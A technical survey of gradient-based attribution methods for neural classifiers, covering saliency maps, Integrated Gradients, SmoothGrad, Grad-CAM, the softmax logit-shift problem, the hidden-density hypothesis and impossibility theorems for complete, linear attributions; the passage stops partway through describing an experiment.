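# Gradient-based explanations of classifiers: when to trust them and what to use instead

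## What gradient-based explanations compute

A gradient-based explanation is a set of numbers that describes how a trained model's output responds to each part of its input. People use such explanations mostly for neural networks, whose millions of learned weights mean little to a reader. When a network labels a photograph "gazelle", the explanation gives each pixel a number, called its attribution; for a sentence, each word gets one. The numbers come from the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input, which standard neural-network software can compute for any input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers, and researchers have since proposed many variants. Developers use these explanations to look for faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017)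 also suggested them as an aid for eye specialists deciding borderline cases with a network that grades diabetic eye disease.

The variants compute different quantities, and some of the disagreement about whether to trust them comes from mistaking one quantity for another.

### Classifiers, logits and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on (pixel brightnesses, for example), and estimates how probable each label is. Researchers call a model that estimates the probability of each label given an input a discriminative model. The network first computes one score per class, the logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

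pₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Here Sₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is its probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one model output with respect to every input feature. The cat probability has a different gradient from the cat logit because the probability also rises when the logits for other classes, such as dog and fox, fall. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the logit when they generated artificial images to typify a class, and they also used the logit to explain individual photographs. S(x) denotes the logit of the class being explained.

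Software computes the gradient by backpropagation. A forward pass runs the input through the network, then a backward pass works from the output to the input, multiplying derivatives layer by layer according to the chain rule. One backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every input feature, however many there are.

### Where the gradient is exact

For a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is the coefficient wᵢ for every input. Changing xᵢ by any amount d therefore changes the logit S(x) by exactly wᵢd. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) begins with this case because the gradient is the model's list of coefficients.

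For other models the gradient gives a linear approximation around the input at hand, the first-order Taylor expansion:

S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + Σᵢ dᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

The approximation's error shrinks faster than the step d. Take S(x) = x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6. For a step of 0.01, the approximation gives a rise of 0.06, and the true rise is 0.0601. For a step of 1, it gives 6, and the true rise is 7. As the step shrinks, the ratio of the true change to the step approaches 6, which is how the derivative is defined. Srinivas (2021), in *Gradient-based Methods for Deep Model Interpretability*, describes gradients as the variation of an output "upon unit variation of an input feature". But the gradient is a rate per unit, and in a nonlinear model, changing the feature by a whole unit may change the output by a different amount.

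Many image networks consist of linear operations and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient describes exactly how the output changes with the input until a ReLU switches on or off. That can happen within a short distance. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping the total too small for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

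### From the plain gradient to contributions

To explain one prediction with the plain gradient, Simonyan and colleagues run the image forward, backpropagate from the logit of the chosen class, and take the absolute value of each derivative. In a colour image they keep the largest of a pixel's three values, one per colour channel. Displayed as a picture, the result is a saliency map:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

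Its brightest pixels are those where the smallest change would alter the logit most. The whole procedure costs one backward pass.

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the map no longer distinguishes pixels that raise the logit from pixels that lower it. But Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave clearer pictures on ordinary photographs, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. They also capped values at about the 99th percentile, because a few outlying pixels could otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. The map's appearance therefore depends on these display choices as well as on the model.

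Sensitivity to a change differs from contribution to a total. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an investor whose capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital when invested in x₂. But if the investor put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, x₁ contributed $105,000 of the final capital and x₂ only $10,000. x₂ therefore ranks higher by gradient and x₁ by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

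Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the contributions. This is the method gradient times input:

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input still takes only one backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with the value zero always gets an attribution of zero. If zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The product can also show a sharp edge that is in the photograph but not in the gradient.

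### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Gradient times input still relies on the slope at a single point, and that slope can vanish even though the feature matters. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 it is flat, or saturated, so its gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet f(2) is 1 and f(0) is 0, and only x could account for the difference.

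Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, measures attributions against a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For f, with baseline 0 and input 2, the line passes through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope of f is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1.

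Sundararajan and colleagues count the gradient's 0 as a defect, because they require any attribution method to give a non-zero value to a feature whose change from the baseline alters the prediction. That requirement already presupposes a particular question. Imagine a lender's score that rises with income up to a threshold and stays level above it, with x as income in multiples of the threshold. An applicant at x = 2 who wonders whether a slightly lower salary would hurt the score should hear "no", and the gradient's 0 is right. If the applicant wants to know how much of the score comes from having that income rather than none, the answer is all of it, and the 1 from Integrated Gradients is right. (Had the comparison been with an income of 1.5, Integrated Gradients would have given 0 as well, so the baseline belongs to the question.)

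Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, computing one gradient at each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation model. Completeness lets users check the calculation, which needs more steps if the attributions do not add up to the difference in outputs.

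The original paper also argued that its axioms single out Integrated Gradients as the natural choice. Other researchers later found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only Integrated Gradients satisfies. How relevant such a proof is to a user depends on how relevant its axioms are to the user's question.

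### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that much of the speckle comes from the rapid fluctuation of derivatives, and that an average over nearby inputs would be more meaningful than the value at one point. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, computes a map M for each copy and averages the maps:

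A = (1/n) Σⱼ M(x + εⱼ), with εⱼ drawn from N(0, σ²)

In the SmoothGrad paper's experiments, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. Each sample requires one backward pass. SmoothGrad can also be combined with other methods, but this can take much more computation. With integrated gradients, for example, 50 noisy copies with 50 integration steps each would require 2,500 backward passes.

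SmoothGrad's average describes the gradient around x rather than the effect of a tiny change at x itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the resulting attributions slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient. The noise level sets how wide a region the average covers. In the saturated function at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 16% of the copies below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad returns about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it returns almost 0.

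Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, so some of the gradients in the average come from impossible images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats this as a separate source of noise and estimates its share at up to 12.62%, using a measure based on the probability of drawing out-of-range values.

### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use the ordinary derivative but change where it is evaluated. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass instead. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the derivative back if its input was positive in the forward pass and otherwise sends back zero. Guided backpropagation also requires the derivative arriving from above to be positive. For three ReLUs with inputs 2, 2 and −1 and arriving derivatives 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1,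 ordinary backpropagation sends back 0.4, −0.5 and 0, while guided backpropagation sends back 0.4, 0 and 0.

Guided backpropagation still takes one backward pass and produces much sharper pictures, but they no longer show a derivative of the output. Springenberg and colleagues call the result "an imputed version" of the gradient. For example, at x = 0.5 the saturated function still has a slope of 1, so raising x raises the output. But its formula subtracts the ReLU, so the derivative arriving at the ReLU is −1. Guided backpropagation discards this negative value and assigns 0 to x. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the method also failed a test of whether its maps respond to the model's weights.

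Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, backpropagate the logit only as far as the last convolutional layer. They average the derivatives over all Z positions of each feature map Aₘ to get one weight per map, add up the maps with those weights, and set negative totals to zero:

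αₘ = (1/Z) Σᵤᵥ ∂S/∂Aₘ(u, v)

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₘ αₘ · Aₘ(u, v))

Users then enlarge the grid L and lay it over the photograph. In the VGG network the grid has only 14 by 14 cells, and enlarging it adds no detail. Grad-CAM separates classes more clearly than the plain gradient does. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog, while guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture for both. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Because it combines feature maps with averaged derivatives, its result is not an input gradient and does not give the effect of changing any pixel. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail, so it also relies on that method's altered ReLU rule.

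### Four questions that users bring

The plain gradient describes exactly how a tiny change to the input would affect the model's output, provided that the derivative exists at that input and the user differentiates the output they care about. Ancona and colleagues note that it can be used to construct adversarial perturbations, which are minimal changes to an input that disrupt the model's output.

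Running the model again on a changed input directly measures the effect of a large change. The gradient can miss this effect. For the saturated function at x = 2, the gradient is 0, but lowering x to 0 reduces the output by 1. Integrated Gradients covers the change from the whole baseline to the whole input, but a feature's attribution need not equal the effect of changing that feature alone. For S = x₁x₂, with both features at 1 and a baseline of 0 for both, it gives each feature ½, but setting only x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1. A single number per feature can't represent this interaction between features. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the other methods they compared match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods agree.

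Asking which features a prediction rested on leaves open what the input is compared with and whether features count singly or together. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its beak or its feathers, either of which suffices. Covering either one alone changes nothing, but covering both removes the label. Ancona and colleagues found something similar with a handwritten digit. They ranked its pixels by the effect of blanking each one alone and, separately, by Integrated Gradients, then removed pixels in each order. The one-at-a-time ranking had the larger effect at first, but the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect after about 20 removals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a single prediction supplies one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many attributions fit until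 someone adds further requirements.

**Does the model use a spurious cue?** A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for predicting it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Wang and colleagues cite a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An attribution describes only one input, so it cannot show how a model behaves over many, but it can raise a suspicion. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Swapping the name in many questions would show how much the model relies on it. A map that doesn't highlight a cue is weaker evidence that the model ignores it, because the plain gradient gives no attribution to a cue whose effect has saturated, even if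 the model depends on it.

### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Stability is how consistent the explanation stays under changes that should not matter. For Nielsen and colleagues, this means that a small perturbation that doesn't change the decision should not significantly change the attributions. Plausibility is how correct an explanation looks to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against conflating plausibility with faithfulness, since an explanation can have either without the other.

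A map can also be faithful without being stable, and vice versa. If a network's derivatives fluctuate between two images that look identical, the plain gradient must fluctuate too, so it is faithful about tiny changes but unstable. A map that shows the same grey square for every photograph would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the model. So when SmoothGrad makes a map steadier, it may be removing meaningless variation or hiding something true about the network. Smilkov and colleagues concede that nobody can tell in advance whether the speckle is meaningless.

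SmoothGrad's developers had no correct map to compare against, so they judged the method by eye on 200 images, checking whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This is mainly a test of plausibility. Simonyan and colleagues used a firmer measure, a contest in locating objects. Boxes drawn from their saliency maps had an error rate of 46.4%, although the network had learned only from image labels. The winning system, which was trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The result shows that the maps carry information about where objects are, but it does not establish what a given prediction rested on. For the model that recognised wolves by snow, a map that highlighted the animal would look better to most people than one that highlighted the snow, but it would be wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats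 plausibility as persuasion, which can succeed regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model was right.

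## Why a class score's gradient may not describe the classifier

Saliency maps and Grad-CAM usually start from the logit of one class. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so all the logits can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that this lets a logit's gradient take any form. They then asked why the maps from ordinary networks look sensible anyway.

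### A term that softmax cancels

Take any classifier and add the same function g(x) to all its logits. The function may depend on the input in any way, as long as it is the same for every class. The new probability of class k is

exp(Sₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(Sₖ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)) = pₖ

Both networks give the same probabilities for every input, so they are the same classifier. But the gradient of each logit with respect to the input changes from ∇Sₖ to ∇Sₖ + ∇g.

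A classifier with two features and two classes might have logits 2x₁ and −2x₁. At x₁ = 0.5 the logits are 1 and −1, and the first class has a probability of about 0.88. If we add 5x₂ to both logits, they become 6 and 4 at x₂ = 1. They still differ by 2, so the probability is still about 0.88. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so a saliency map of that logit would rank x₂ above x₁, although x₂ has no effect on any probability. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero have the same problem when they explain the logit, because both attribute 1 to x₁ and 5 to x₂.

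The gradient (2, 5) correctly describes the logit, which rises by 5 for each unit increase in x₂. It is misleading only for a user who wants to know what would change the prediction.

*AutoTool* (2025) proves that, for any softmax, two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by one number common to all classes. This result applies to scores that go straight into softmax. Some networks first squash their logits with a nonlinear function, and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that a shift before the squashing does change the predictions.

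Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer and added 10 times that sum to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Checking only the network's outputs would not reveal the alteration, and further training would not undo it, because the loss does not depend on the added term.

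### Differentiating a comparison between classes

The shared term cancels in a logit difference:

∇[(S₁ + g) − (S₂ + g)] = ∇S₁ − ∇S₂

In the example this gradient is (4, 0) both before and after the change. It still takes only one backward pass, but the user has to name a rival class, so the question becomes "why this class rather than that one?" The log-probability compares the class with all the others at once:

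∇log pₖ = ∇Sₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇Sⱼ

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the ∇g in the first term cancels the ∇g in the second. At x₁ = 0.5, the gradient is about (0.48, 0) whether or not 5x₂ is included.

In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang reached the same remedy by starting from linear models. Their weighted contrast takes class k's gradient and subtracts the average of the other classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. The result is the log-probability's gradient divided by 1 − pₖ, so the two maps differ only in overall scale.

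In their example, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 for the correct class and 0.731 for northern fulmar. Blurring the regions that count against "albatross" should raise the albatross probability. Blurring the regions selected with ordinary Grad-CAM lowered it to 0.013, while blurring those selected with the weighted contrast raised it to 0.835.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found the same pattern across a collection of bird photographs. They used images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. The share was 0.288 before any blurring. Keeping only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second class, and blurring the rest, raised it to 0.461 with the logit map and to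 0.759 with the weighted contrast. Keeping only the regions marked as counting against that class should have lowered the share. It fell to 0.199 with the weighted contrast, but rose to 0.402 with the logit map.

Cancelling the shared term g isn't enough by itself. The mean contrast also removes g, by subtracting the plain average of the other classes' gradients. Eriksson and colleagues tested nine ImageNet networks by changing images slightly in the direction of each gradient. The logit gradient and the mean contrast increased the logit, while the weighted contrast and the difference from the strongest rival increased the probability and the accuracy. With a thousand classes, a plain average mostly reflects classes the network was unlikely to predict.

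Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, warn that two training runs could end with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients, but they give no example. The way classifiers are trained makes a large difference less likely. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum. The logits then tend to average close to zero, so a term shared by all of them is likely to be small. The bird experiment is consistent with this. The mean contrast subtracts the other classes' average, which would have removed a large shared term, but Eriksson and colleagues found the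 resulting maps extremely similar to the originals.

Whether to use logits or probabilities in practice is still somewhat disputed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. For plain-gradient methods, the better choice varied. This may be partly because the gradient of a probability shrinks as the model becomes confident.

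### What the remedy leaves unsolved

*GAUGE* (2026) argues for keeping the logit because of this fading. The derivative of a class's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − pₖ, so at a probability of 0.999 that logit contributes only a thousandth of its gradient to the log-probability's gradient. In the two-class example at x₁ = 5, the log-probability's gradient with respect to x₁ is about 0.000000008. Srinivas and Fleuret add that noise left over from training can easily outweigh such small values. The logit difference also avoids this problem, since its gradient in the example is (4, 0) everywhere.

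In their supplementary material, Srinivas and Fleuret describe a different problem, which no choice of output removes. They add a small, high-frequency term, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the derivative with respect to each feature by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the derivative can change by 10. Two models can therefore have almost the same losses and very different loss gradients.

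The same thing can happen to a logit difference. If we add 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) to the first logit alone, the gradient with respect to x₂ swings between −10 and 10, while the gradient with respect to x₁ stays at 4. The added term changes no probability by more than 0.00025. The gradient is still right for infinitesimal changes to the input, but x₂ is irrelevant for any change large enough to notice.

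More training data may not help. *DiffRatio* (2025), which uses classifiers to train image generators, notes that a classifier's estimated log-odds can converge on the true values while their input gradients do not, unless the functions also meet a smoothness condition. A smoothness constraint can limit ripples, but it wouldn't remove a term added to every class score, such as 5x₂, which is already perfectly smooth. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret as a reason to take gradients from adversarially trained classifiers. But adversarial training can't rule out a shared term either, because it acts through the loss, which the term doesn't change.

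### Why ordinary maps might still look sensible

Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a logit's gradient describes a model of the images themselves, hidden inside the classifier. Suppose that the exponential of each logit measures how common an image x with label k is:

p(x, k) = exp(Sₖ(x)) / Z

Here Z is the total over all images and labels, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Working out the probability of the label given the image from this formula gives back softmax exactly. If all classes are equally common, the log-density of images within class k is the logit plus a constant, and so

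∇log p(x | k) = ∇Sₖ(x)

On this reading, a pixel in the "gazelle" map is bright because changing it would make the picture more or less typical of gazelle photographs. That may have little to do with why the network chose "gazelle" over "antelope".

The reading also explains what the shared term is. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, write the joint log-probability as a sum:

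log p(x, k) = log p(k | x) + log p(x)

Adding g to every logit changes the second part, the model's implied density over images, but not the first. Classifier training fits only the first part. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) therefore trains the classifier with an extra class made of noise and compares the other classes with it to get a real density.

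The formula can be applied to almost any classifier, so applying it doesn't show whether the hidden density is good. The hypothesis is that in ordinary networks this density happens to resemble the true distribution of images in each class, and that the resemblance gives the maps their structure. In his thesis, Srinivas limits the claim to "a subset" of gradient-based saliency maps.

### The score-matching experiments

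To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret made the hidden density better or worse and looked at what happened to the maps. They used score-matching, a technique that fits the gradient of a model's log-density to that of the data. The data's gradient is unknown, but a result from 2005 by Aapo Hyvärinen shows that minimising the following average over the training images has the same effect:

E[ trace(∇²Sₖ) + ½‖∇Sₖ‖² ]

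The trace is the sum of the logit's second derivatives, a measure of its curvature. A negative trace together with a small gradient puts each training image near a peak of the density. Computing the trace exactly would be too slow, so it was estimated from how much the logit changes when a little noise is added to the image. An extra penalty kept the trace from decreasing without limit.

They trained an 18-layer ResNet, a common image network, in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One of the four, "anti-score-matching", pushes the trace up instead of down. To judge the hidden densities, they generated images of each class by starting from random inputs and following the logit's gradient uphill, then had a separately trained classifier label the images.

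| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on the size of the logit gradient | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

To test the maps, they replaced the pixels rated least relevant with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. They avoided the usual measure, the change in the logit, because in their view it tests the hidden density. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept the most accuracy, and the anti-score-matched one kept the least. Some networks may just be less affected by missing pixels, so they ran a second test in which they used the gradients of all four networks to choose the pixels but classified the images only with the standard network. The ranking was similar in this test and on CIFAR-10, which has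 ten classes. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks also looked less noisy.

This is decent evidence that training which improves the hidden density also improves the maps by these measures, but much weaker evidence about why ordinary maps look sensible. The hypothesis is supposed to explain the maps of standard networks, yet the standard network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its hidden density matched the data poorly. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why standard training should produce a match at all.

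The penalty on gradient size also fits the hypothesis poorly, because it contains no explicit density objective yet produced more recognisable images than score-matching did. Score-matching itself includes a penalty on gradient size, so smaller gradients might account for much of the improvement in both networks. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) argues that a penalty on input gradients smooths the hidden density, which could reconcile this result with the hypothesis, but smoothing a density doesn't necessarily make it accurate. When Srinivas and Fleuret varied the settings of score-matching, the share of recognisable images ranged widely, and at some settings with reasonable accuracy it was about 41%, well below the standard network's. Other settings did much better, and one reached 85.64% with a test accuracy of 75.37%, so the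 drop of nearly six points in the main experiment is not inevitable.

In the second pixel test, gradients from other networks identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. Those gradients can't have described the standard network's particular computations, since they came from networks with different weights. They may have reflected where objects usually are in photographs, which helps predict which pixels any competent classifier can do without.

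Part of the explanation may also be simpler. If the logits of an ordinary network average close to zero, the gradient of one logit is nearly proportional to its mean contrast, which the probabilities fully determine. The map would then carry some information about the classification even without a hidden density. Srinivas and Fleuret's claim that single logits are meaningless on their own holds for an arbitrary network, but it may be too strong for networks trained in the usual way. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only with score-matched or gradient-penalised networks. The first option is easy to follow by differentiating a logit difference instead. The second requires retraining the model, so the user would be explaining a different classifier.

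### Later tests of the hypothesis

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) compared classifiers' gradients with an independent estimate of the gradient of the data density. The estimate came from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They scored the resemblance with a measure of visual similarity that tracks human judgement. On CIFAR-10, they used several methods to train networks to be robust, to varying degrees, to small changes in the input. The resemblance increased with robustness up to a moderate level, then declined, and accuracy dropped steeply at the highest levels of robustness. The gradients of networks with little or no robustness training did not resemble the density's gradient.

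That supports a link between sensible-looking maps and the density of images in robust networks, but it gives little support to the idea that ordinary training produces the match by accident.

Srinivas and colleagues also changed the theory by dividing an image into a signal, which bears on the label, and a distractor, such as an irrelevant background. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier involve only the signal, so good maps don't require a faithful model of the whole image. Their proof concerns the gradient of the probability, which isn't affected by a term shared by all the class scores, so the explanation again depends on what distinguishes the classes. In a small experiment, they added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger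 in a robust network. When the background itself predicts the label, the image can't be divided this way, and even the best classifier's gradients may not single out the object.

Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the hidden density more directly. They trained networks with the same architecture and data, changing only the balance between predicting labels and modelling images, and compared the networks' attribution maps with maps of where people clicked to mark the informative parts of a photograph. Agreement was highest at an intermediate balance. Srinivas and Fleuret would expect the improvement over pure label prediction. The decline at the other extreme doesn't contradict their account, because a network trained only to model images gets no labels and so isn't trained to tell the classes apart. But agreement with people's clicks measures plausibility, and a classifier can use the same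 parts of an image as people do without its logit gradient explaining the decision.

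## What attributions that add up to the output can reveal

Many people use Integrated Gradients because its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, a property called completeness. But people often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution near zero to mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference from such attributions is reliable for reasonably flexible models. They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero attributions that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

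That study used SHAP, a popular method from game theory. SHAP starts from baseline values, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. It doesn't use gradients, but it shares the two properties of Integrated Gradients that the proof depends on.

### What completeness and linearity leave open

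Bilodeau and colleagues allow the baseline to be a whole distribution of inputs, such as the training data, as well as a single input. Completeness then means that

Σⱼ Aⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where E is the average over baseline inputs X. Linearity concerns models that add up separate functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). For these, feature j must get the same attribution as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. And if fⱼ were the whole model, completeness would give its only feature the entire difference in output. The two conditions together therefore fix the attribution:

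Aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

Only the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline appear in this formula. The slope at the input does not.

Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare three functions of one feature t:

| Function | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 1 | +1 |
| Rises from 0 at slope 2 until t = 0.75, then falls at slope 2 | 1 | −2 |
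| Falls from 1 to 0.75 at t = 0.75, then rises at slope 1 | 0 | +1 |

The second function peaks at 1.5 and falls to 1 at the input. Integrated Gradients averages its slope along the way, which gives 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, the same as for the first function, f(t) = t. But if t rises from 1 to 1.1, the first function rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.8. The plain gradient distinguishes the two. The third function gets an attribution of zero, although it responds to t as strongly at the input as the first does.

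All three attributions correctly give the effect of moving t from 0 to 1. The error comes from using them to answer a question about small changes near the input.

### Framing the inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test to show that no better way of interpreting the attributions would help. Suppose the null hypothesis is that, near the input, the output rises as the feature increases, and the alternative is that the output falls. The user sees an attribution A and rejects the null hypothesis with probability r(A), where r can be any rule the user chooses.

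Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both refer to the worst case: specificity is the lowest such probability among all models that satisfy the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest among all models that satisfy the alternative. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule that relies on a complete and linear method can beat this:

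specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The first two functions in the table are enough to prove it for their case. Both have an attribution of 1, so the user must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, r(1), for each. The null hypothesis is true for the first function and false for the second, so specificity is at most 1 − r(1) and sensitivity is at most r(1). Their sum is therefore at most 1.

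The general proof constructs such pairs from any model behaviour within a distance δ of the input and any attribution. The function keeps the chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood and continues as a straight line outside it, with the slope set so that the average over the baseline produces the chosen attribution. The user therefore can't use the attribution to distinguish between any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling or flat and changing. The distinction between flat and changing matters for spurious cues, because a user needs it to know whether a model responds to a hospital's tag.

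The construction assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood, as a black image usually does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains the functions with the attached lines. Ordinary neural networks meet this second assumption because large enough ReLU networks can represent any continuous piecewise linear function.

### How often would a trained model mislead?

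Because specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, one pair of models is enough to prove the theorem. But a user has one trained network, and the theorem doesn't show how often training produces networks that bend in the wrong place, which may be rare.

In one calculation, Bilodeau and colleagues average over functions of the form f(t) = atⁿ − t, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, to find how often the attribution and the slope at the input have opposite signs. With n = 2, an input of 1 and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. In the published proposition, the signs disagree more than 25% of the time for a range of baselines, but the proof requires the baseline to average zero, a condition missing from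 the statement. With a single baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time, so the error rate depends heavily on the baseline.

They trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of eight real datasets. Five were tables: wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein locations in E. coli and the age of abalone. The other three were image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. Average test accuracy was between 80% and 100% on the seven classification tasks, and the networks that predicted abalone age had a mean squared error of 4.5.

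For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time to 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. On images they did this for a sample of ten pixels. Running the networks on these altered inputs gave the true answers to two questions:

- Is the output higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down? This matters for recourse, meaning advice to a person about what to change to get a better decision.
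- Does the output vary more than it does for 80% of comparable changes? This was their test for sensitivity to a possible spurious cue.

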